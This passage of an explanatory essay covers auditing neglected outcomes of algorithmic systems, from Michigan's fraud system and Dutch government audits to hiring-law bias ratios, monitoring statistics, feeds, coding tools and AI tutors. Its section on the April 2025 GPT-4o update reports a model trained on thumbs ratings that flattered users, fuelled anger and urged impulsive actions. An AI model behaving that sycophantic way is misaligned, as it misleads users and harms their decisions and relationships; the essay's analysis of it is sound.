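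Refunds covered the money taken. Carr reports that in the meantime some families faced foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and years of failed credit checks. The agency's published results include none of these, although court and credit records could have shown how common they were.

A lawsuit went further but covered fewer people. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages on the argument that the state had taken their money without due process. A mediator with access to detailed records then worked out how many people the system had affected and how much the state had taken and repaid. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), an earlier ruling had limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March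 2015. About 3,000 people shared the $20 million settlement, while the agency's review had covered nearly 50,000. Because filing deadlines can exclude most of the people harmed, a settlement is a poor guide to the scale of the harm.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending, instead wrote a list of requirements first and then tested algorithms against it. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) sets out the list, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The court consulted many government bodies when writing the list.

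The Netherlands Court of Audit selected nine systems in use for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), favouring those with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse. Three met every requirement. They match traffic fines to number plates, check benefit payments, and decide whether people are medically fit to drive.

The other six failed for various reasons. The police did not check their crime-forecasting software, the Criminality Anticipation System, for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not check for itself whether its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on responsibilities with the supplier. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

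These are serious failings that an outsider might never have discovered. But they concern how an organisation manages an algorithm, and the audit's new measure was compliance, not an effect on people. The audit failed the housing-benefit system for weak IT controls without establishing whether it wrongly refused tenants, and passed the medical system without establishing how many safe drivers lost their licence. A fixed list is still a good first step, because auditors can use it to compare very different systems cheaply and can look next at those that lack a bias check.

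The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the reply from the minister responsible for digital government, who promised immediate action. The court also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When one agency did so, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

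Progress since then has been uneven. The police have discontinued the Criminality Anticipation System, according to NL Times, though not necessarily because of the audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's follow-up, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), found that only 5 per cent of central government's AI systems were in the public algorithm register, although about two-thirds of the systems had no direct effect on the public. In February 2026, inspectors criticised tools that the probation service uses to predict reoffending in about 44,000 cases a year. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time and that one of its algorithms did not meet government standards. Judges use the resulting reports in sentencing and release decisions.

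### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when legislators fix the measure in advance. An employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

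Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women for interviews, the ratio for women is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. For tools that produce a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the audit requirement, though it may have broken other laws against discrimination.

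A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would get a ratio close to 1. The required audit does not cover whether the tool selects people who can do the job, how it treats older or disabled applicants, or who gave up halfway through an online test. It also leaves out people who never saw the advert and anything that happens to applicants after the decision. The ratio is still useful, because a large gap between groups needs explaining and employers might otherwise never calculate it. Unusually, neither the employer nor the vendor chose it as the outcome to measure.

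Few employers seem to have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules.

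The New York State Comptroller, a separate office from the city's, published an audit of enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. This approach was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant may not know that a tool was involved, let alone that the employer should have had it audited. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one apparent problem, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

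### What the law requires after deployment

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The monitoring checks whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. The provider writes the monitoring plan, and so largely decides which effects on people to look for. A separate article requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights. Legislators chose these harms, but a provider reports an incident only once it has noticed it and suspects that its system caused it, so wrongful suspensions spread over 140 households might never qualify for reporting.

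The original timetable applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on Article 72 should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to their system. Older systems may have longer. As first enacted, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance.

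US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when the system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must assess the likely impacts of such a system before using it and then monitor it for harm. The agency must also seek feedback from users and the public, and offer people a way to appeal. Someone who did not develop the system must review the assessment, but that person can work for the same agency. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind states or cities, so it would not have applied to Michigan's agency.

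Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to addressing the problem of omitted outcomes. It requires federal departments to monitor their systems on a schedule for unintended outcomes and to publish information on how well each system meets its programme's objectives. Systems with more than a minor impact also need a peer review, and the reviewers may come from outside government. But they examine the system before launch, and the department decides which unintended outcomes to look for afterwards.

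None of these three regimes requires an operator to track an outcome that an outsider has chosen for that system. The EU Act does let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, demand documentation and request technical testing if the documentation is not enough. They could use these powers to raise an outcome that the provider ignored, but they have to suspect a problem first.

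An organisation can go further than the law requires. The council in the invented city could let its housing department name one outcome, most obviously evictions, for the fraud unit to report each year. It could also make the supplier's next contract depend on handing over the decision log.

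## Monitor the omitted outcomes over time

With an annual eviction figure, the hypothetical council would know more than it does now, but it could miss a harm that began in January until the following year. To intervene sooner, it has to collect some measures every month or quarter and decide in advance which results count as an alarm. Most monitoring of algorithms tracks the software's performance instead, so it can miss a growing harm to people when the software is running without faults.

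### What organisations usually monitor

Technical teams generally watch four things: inputs (whether data arrive complete and on time), outputs (how many people get a high score), drift (whether new cases still resemble those the model learned from) and accuracy. Software can check the first three within hours or days. Accuracy takes longer because teams can't tell whether a prediction was right until the outcome, or label, is recorded. This wait is called label delay. In the invented city, a suspension counts as wrongful only after investigators clear the claimant.

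*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), draws on 87 papers and three expert workshops to divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it asks | Example from the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Hit rate |
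| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours when no scores are available |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to the people who deal with it? | How often caseworkers overrule the score |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Claimants learning which answers lower a score |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether staff send the required notices |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Evictions after a suspension |

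Operational and compliance monitoring came up less often than the other categories, both in the papers and at the workshops. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. These proportions show what experts discuss, which may differ from what organisations do.

Workshop participants were still asking how to define large-scale impacts, which come closest to omitted outcomes. Rao and colleagues report that there are no settled measures of benefit to people, and that the effects of openly released models are hard to trace because no central body sees who uses them. Incident databases log events one at a time, so they can miss a harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". The invented city's extra suspensions are easier to observe because each has a file,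 but no single file looks like an incident.

Rao and colleagues also exclude measurements of society at large, covering only the system and what it interacts with directly. That makes the subject manageable, but a city that limited its monitoring in the same way would track the score but not eviction records.

### What the US medical regulator has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices that use AI. In a request for comment that closed on 1 December 2025, the FDA (2025) asked for ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in the devices' performance once they are in use, but performance is narrower than benefit to patients.

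In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covered monitoring after sale among other topics. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate. In November ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, said it would work with the agency to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the tracking framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

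Such a scheme could reveal a lot, because few AI medical devices appear to have been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for only three. Lunde's searches could have missed unpublished work by hospitals, but even ten times as many evaluations would leave nearly all the devices untested on such outcomes.

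### Fast signals first, outcomes as confirmation

One response to label delay is to act on technical signals as soon as they change and use outcomes later to confirm the problem. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides evidence for this from four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation used unaltered for 18 to 24 months. The study measured each system's AUC (how well it ranks patients) and calibration (whether predicted risks match how often the event happens). A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

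| What the system predicts | Wait for the outcome | AUC before launch | AUC after six months | Slope before launch | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

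The "after six months" columns cover everything from the seventh month onwards. During the first six months, the AUC of the deterioration and sepsis models fell by only 0.01, but their slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem late.

A hospital can detect missing inputs and late data on the day the gaps appear, without any outcome data. Both tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in patients' demographics did. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

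Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a more elaborate alarm on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They simulated the use of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The alarm compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, so it needs no record of who died. It detected changes in how often one hospital ran two blood tests, which coincided with a fall of 0.12 in the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease. An upgrade to a third blood test did not set off the alarm.

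These results justify checking the fast signals first, but Kopanitsa found that they changed before or alongside the decline, so they won't always give advance warning. Calibration, like AUC, needs recorded outcomes, so monitoring it doesn't avoid label delay. The scan model lost 0.03 of its AUC in the first six months, so its calibration did not clearly worsen first. Some of the apparent decline might even be success, as with the invented hospital's alert.

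A more serious objection is that monitoring the model cannot detect an outcome that nobody built into it. In the year that wrongful suspensions more than doubled in the invented city, every data field could still have arrived on time, the scores could have stayed well calibrated and the hit rate could have held at 30 per cent. Kopanitsa chose not to study later patient outcomes, so the study cannot show whether missing data gives any warning of harm to patients.

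The objection is right about technical signals, but other signals are fast too. Within the first month, the city could have seen that investigations were rising towards 1,000 a year. It can count suspensions on the day staff impose them, rent arrears after three months and evictions after 18 months. It can then use each later figure to check how well the earlier one predicted it. If the city chooses quick measures from the map of consequences as well as from the software's logs, it has a chance of catching a harm that its model was not designed to predict.

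Researchers have barely tested whether such a plan protects people, even in medicine. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found 1,214 records on evaluating medical AI after development, but only 18 studies met their criteria. They sorted the 18 into five groups, only one of which covers the monitoring of systems in use. The evidence in that group was limited, came from high-income settings and was weighted towards radiology. None of the 18 studies was a prospective trial of an intervention, so none compared patients under different monitoring schemes.

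One of the 18 studies covers a service for assessing skin lesions, where consultants gave cases a second reading and staff tracked patients who came back. That comes close to an independent outcome measure. El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search regulators' databases or hospitals' internal reports, so monitoring in practice may be somewhat more advanced than the published studies suggest.

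### An alarm for wrongful suspensions

A simple alarm for the invented city compares each new count of wrongful suspensions with a limit based on the old average, m:

Alarm limit = m + 3√m

When events are fairly rare and independent, the count varies from one period to the next with a standard deviation of about √m. The limit therefore allows for three standard deviations of chance variation. The city had 64 wrongful suspensions a year before the score and has 140 now.

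| Invented figures | Old average | Alarm limit | New average | Chance that a given period exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 5.3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 39% |
| Quarterly | 16 | 28 | 35 | 87% |

Suspensions have more than doubled, but the new monthly average is still below the monthly limit. Because individual months vary, the monthly chart has a 77 per cent chance of signalling at least once in the first quarter. But a single signal between two months without one is easy to dismiss. The quarterly chart is more likely to signal in that quarter, and would signal in most later quarters.

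The convention of setting the limit at three standard deviations comes from factories, where stopping the line for a false alarm is expensive. On the quarterly chart, that limit would produce a false alarm about once a century. This is far too cautious for a city that can respond to an alarm by spending an afternoon reading files. Using two standard deviations would lower the limit to 24, produce a false alarm about once every 11 years, and give a 97 per cent chance of catching the rise in the first quarter.

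A running total of each quarter's excess over 16 detects smaller increases sooner. If suspensions rose from 16 to 20 a quarter, it would take about seven years on average for a quarterly count to exceed the limit of 28. The running total would reach about 32 after two years, nearly three times the 11 or so typical of chance alone.

The calculation assumes that suspensions are independent, but a single computer fault could suspend thirty households in one day. The baseline also comes from only one year, and a count of 64 is compatible with a true rate from about 50 to 80, so the city should use several earlier years if it has them. It should also keep the baseline fixed, because recalculating it from the latest year would raise the quarterly limit to about 53 and stop the alarm.

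Charting the share of cleared people who were wrongly suspended would have missed the problem. The city wrongly suspended 64 of 320 cleared people before and 140 of 700 afterwards, which is 20 per cent both times. Wrongful suspensions per 1,000 households on the benefit would have risen, provided the number of households stayed about the same. The share is still worth charting, because it would rise if staff became quicker to suspend payments.

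Someone also has to act on the alarm. Health Data Management reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The hypothetical city might give its head of housing the power to halt new suspensions until someone outside the fraud unit has read the quarter's files.

### Tying continued use to collecting outcomes

An operator with a popular system has little reason to collect figures that could count against it. Health systems can create a reason through an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. The payer funds a promising treatment before the evidence is complete, on condition that hospitals or manufacturers collect outcomes the payer has named. It then uses the data to decide whether to continue, restrict or stop the funding.

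In the 1990s Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for surgery to remove diseased lung tissue from people with severe emphysema only if they had it as part of a randomised trial. The trial of 1,218 patients found no overall gain in survival. It also identified a group of very ill patients for whom the operation was dangerous. In that group, 16 per cent of those who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of those who had medical treatment alone. Medicare then covered the surgery only for the kinds of patient it seemed to help.

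Most monitoring schemes require something less rigorous than a trial. When Medicare agreed in 2012 to pay for replacing heart valves through a catheter, it required hospitals to enter patients in a national registry that recorded deaths, strokes and quality of life, among other outcomes. A registry can reveal a high death rate, but it has no comparison group of its own.

Britain's scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs, which began in 2002, shows how much that matters. The health service paid for the drugs and followed about 5,000 patients, and prices were supposed to fall if the drugs did less than expected. The first results, in 2009, were worse than the forecast based on untreated patients from the past, but the scheme's advisers thought it too early to cut prices. Later analyses using a different set of past patients were more favourable. Without an agreed comparator, the two sides can still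 disagree about whether the drugs met expectations, even after ten years of data.

The invented council could renew the score for one year at a time, on condition that the fraud unit reports wrongful suspensions each quarter and evictions at 18 months. Permission should lapse automatically if the figures don't arrive, since otherwise the unit gains by being late. A few offices should keep choosing claims by judgement to give the council a comparison. The first evictions data will take more than a year to arrive, so the council would have to base the first renewal on suspensions and arrears.

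### When the new measure becomes a target

Conditions like these may make the new measure less reliable. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to track. Researchers call this Campbell's law. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named the closely related Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring, along with the tendency to look only where data are easy to find.

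Suppose the hypothetical fraud unit has to reduce wrongful suspensions. Caseworkers recheck the 140 suspended households they were about to clear, find that 50 of them were once overpaid by a few pounds, and record these as overpayments. All 140 households still went without money, but the recorded number of wrongful suspensions falls to 90 a year, or about 23 a quarter, which is below both alarm limits. The hit rate rises from 30 to 35 per cent.

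Schools provide some of the best evidence of how large this effect can be. In 1991 the education researcher Daniel Koretz and his colleagues studied a large American school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year at the switch, then recovered over the next four years. When the researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes, pupils scored about half a year lower on it than on the new one. Pupils in the district had done well on the old test when it counted, so unfamiliar content is a poor explanation for the gap. Much of the recovery seems to have been specific to the test teachers were preparing pupils for.

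Koretz and Sheila Barron found a similar pattern in Kentucky, which rewarded or penalised schools according to a state test. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Kentucky's reading scores did not rise on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which samples pupils and gives no results for individual schools. Maths gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on the national one.

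Part of such a gap can be legitimate if teachers taught useful skills that the national test doesn't cover. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that has no consequences, but low effort in both years would lower both scores and would not by itself hide an improvement.

The national test works as an audit because no Kentucky teacher gained anything by preparing pupils for it. A city could copy this by keeping some of its outcome measures secret, or by changing them every year. Koretz has proposed a similar method for schools, placing a few unfamiliar questions in the main test and comparing the results.

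Secrecy is a problem in a public office, though, because claimants cannot object to the omission of a harm if they don't know which harms the city counts, and staff can fairly complain about being judged by a standard that nobody told them about. A reviewer who picks the measure in private could also pick the one that gives the preferred answer. Changing the measures every year causes a different problem, because an alarm depends on tracking the same measure for a long time.

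It is better to publish the outcomes and their definitions, keep the main ones fixed, and keep secret only which cases the auditors will check. Tax offices similarly publish their rules without revealing in advance whose returns they will examine. In the invented city, an outside auditor could draw 30 of the year's 350 recorded overpayments at random and re-read the files. If 50 of the 350 were trivial sums found after a suspension, the sample would include about four of them on average, and at least one about 99 times in 100.

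## Apply the method to assistants, feeds and productivity tools

The hypothetical fraud score leads to one kind of decision, and every suspension leaves a file that an auditor can open. A chat assistant has no equivalent decision or file. One person uses it to revise for an exam and another to ask whether to leave a marriage, and the company that runs it usually sees only the conversation. Operators of assistants, social media feeds and coding tools count return visits, ratings or the volume of work produced, but most effects on people happen outside the product.

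An audit of such a product therefore has to start with the reviewer picking one group of people and one thing they use the product to do. The reviewer then looks for an outsider who could record how that use turned out.

| Product and use | What the operator can easily count | An outside outcome | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, for following politics | Replies, reposts, time spent | How users feel about the other side | Survey researchers |
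| Coding tool, for building apps | Lines of code | Whether anyone uses the app | App stores |
| Tutor, for a maths course | Sessions, messages | Marks in an independent test | Outside examiners |
| Assistant, for personal advice | Return visits, thumbs-up ratings | Whether a quarrel was mended | The people involved |

The comparator is also harder to define. Someone who loses access to one assistant can switch to another, so a single product may have little effect even if AI in general has a large one.

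### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company released it.

Developers train such models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce responses that score higher. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

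Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. Managers had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and they released the update.

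The A/B test was a poor check because OpenAI counts thumbs ratings, among other things, in such tests, and the same kind of rating had helped train this version. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in the test too. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it, so the gap in testing was not a simple oversight.

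By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

These are sensible changes, but they mostly concern how the model responds. OpenAI's account contains no figures on what happened to people who acted on bad advice. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them acted on bad advice, that would be 5,000 people, and a company that studies only conversations might never learn what happened to any of them.

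### Forecasting return visits

A/B tests are slow, and companies can run only a limited number at once. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta describe a way to forecast which versions of an assistant will raise engagement before any user tries them. They trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. They then ran each new version on 4,832 fixed examples, scored its responses, and converted the difference from the existing version's scores into a forecast of the change in engagement.

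The best test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments run after the method was final. The tool made 75 firm forecasts. Of these, 58 matched a statistically clear result, 17 were for versions whose real effect was unclear, and none pointed the wrong way. It missed 10 of the 68 clear effects. The classifier's score alone pointed the wrong way 31 times, mostly because it misjudged versions that were more or less capable than the existing one. For versions of similar capability, which Meta mainly uses the tool to compare, the improvement over the classifier alone was too small to confirm.

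This is stronger validation than most surrogates get, because it compares forecasts with the results of randomised experiments. But the final outcome in those experiments is engagement. According to the paper's ethics section, "the optimization target is not user welfare". A person may come back within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and both cases count as successes under the label.

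Li and colleagues recommend using the tool only to choose which versions to test, and leave the launch decision to experiments and human review. That safeguard is weaker if the experiments also measure engagement. A version that solves people's problems in one visit could score low and never reach a test that would show its value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how often the tool would discard a version that helps users. An operator could find out by testing a few randomly chosen low-scoring versions and asking people a week later whether their problem was solved.

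### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Engagement would be a better guide if people mostly engaged with what they valued. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

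Every user judged both sets, so differences between users cannot explain the results. The comparison with followed accounts also separates the effect of the ranking from users' choice of whom to follow, though past rankings may have influenced that choice. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
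| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranking's selection slightly better overall, but in politics it selected posts they said they wanted less. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking, so a review based on time spent would have missed the problem.

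Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten posts each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it removed posts from the other political side and posts hostile to the user's own side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. A platform that adopted this ranking might make its users happier while showing them less of what their political opponents think.

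A small change, breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, seemed to make the simulated feed much less hostile without showing readers more posts from their own side. The analysis was exploratory, though, and a real platform would have far more than twenty posts to choose from.

The participants were younger than American Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study also measured only reactions to individual posts. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months. The Twitter audit is therefore good evidence of which posts the ranking selected, but much weaker evidence that the ranking changed anyone's politics.

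Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later study of 715 X users, in which researchers surveyed people about 19 basic values. They found a similar mismatch, with the feed more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by users' stated values, but they warn that it too could end up echoing people's tastes.

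### More code, fewer extra releases

Coding tools are easier to audit because software passes through recorded stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with current developers who appear not to use AI would have been less reliable, because many of them probably use it privately.

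Developers using the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose 140 per cent, which is a fairer comparison with the 30 per cent rise in releases.

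Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. In a simplified version of their model, the output of a stage, Y, depends on the code supplied to it, X, and on human effort, H:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort, which makes them poor substitutes. The equal weights are invented for illustration. If X and H both start at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. With unlimited code and no extra human effort, it rises by only 26 per cent.

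The study also measured use of new apps, an outcome outside the developers' control. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of four large app marketplaces. Either many of the new apps are poor or people are slow to discover good ones, and the data cannot show which.

The extra code may still be useful. App stores don't cover software that companies build for themselves, and one release may now contain more improvements than before. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps because they were about to start a large project. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check, so the timing of adoption is less likely to explain the whole increase.

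Output figures also don't measure how the faster pace affects workers. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 employees. The researchers warned that employers may come to expect the higher output regularly, which could lead to pressure and burnout. A study of one firm without a comparison group cannot establish that effect, but a reviewer could easily add working hours and staff turnover to the outcomes measured.

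### Why tutoring trials disagree

Two randomised trials of AI tutors had opposite results in 2026. The University of Maryland tested its study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reported in October that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reported that maths scores in Sierra Leone rose by 0.26 standard deviations in classes that used Gemini.

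| | Maryland | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 undergraduates | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over |
| Unit randomised | 30 instructors | 48 classrooms |
| Use | About 15% ever tried it | 69% used it for at least 12 hours |
| Setting | Students' own time | Pairs, in lessons that teachers planned |
| Outcome | Final course grades | Tests by an outside organisation |

The low use at Maryland makes the result hard to explain. If an offer affects people only through use, then:

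Effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it

Dividing the Maryland estimate of −0.37 by 0.15 gives an effect of about −2.5 standard deviations, if use was as low in these sections as overall. An effect that large would move a typical student into the bottom 1 per cent. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that about 40 per cent of those who tried the assistant had only one session, and considers the estimated effects implausible.

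Bartanen is probably right that use of the assistant did not cause most of the drop. Offering it might have contributed in another way, for example by making students feel freer to use other AI tools. The drop could also be due to chance, because a few strict markers among 30 instructors could shift the average a good deal. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level. Grades also fail one of the tests for an independent measure, since instructors usually award them and knew whether their class had the assistant.

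In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial in which adding the tutor did not produce the hoped-for gains. The way students used it suggests why. They classify 74 per cent of requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 per cent as seeking feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it.

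In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, had pupils work through it with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same training. The outside organisation scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. This is a much better outcome measure. However, Google ran the trial of its own product, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and the confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

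The average gain also hides a large difference between stronger and weaker pupils. Google estimates that a pupil who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who began one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The headline result is therefore of little use to a ministry trying to help pupils who have fallen behind.

Other trials suggest that design matters more than whether a class has AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors improved learning with tools they built themselves, such as a practice-problem tutor that withholds the final answer. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, those with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately, so a company that counted only questions attempted would have recorded a failure.

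A tool can help one person while harming another person's learning. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI-assisted teaching left students less motivated and may have undermined their learning. Teachers did save time, but a school that measured only the hours saved would have missed these effects on students.

### Assistants and well-being

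Trials of well-being are fewer. The best known, reported in March 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may talk to it more. Everyone had the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse for well-being than not using one.

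In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among those with the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. Participants knew which group they were in, so part of the difference may come from hope among those with the chatbot and disappointment among those left waiting. Clinical staff also supervised the chatbot, so the result does not carry over to a general assistant that someone uses without supervision.

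In the study most relevant to the GPT-4o episode, which appeared in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so both of the operator's usual measures improved while willingness to repair the relationship fell. The study measured intentions over a short period, not whether friendships ended.

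### Self-selection and privacy

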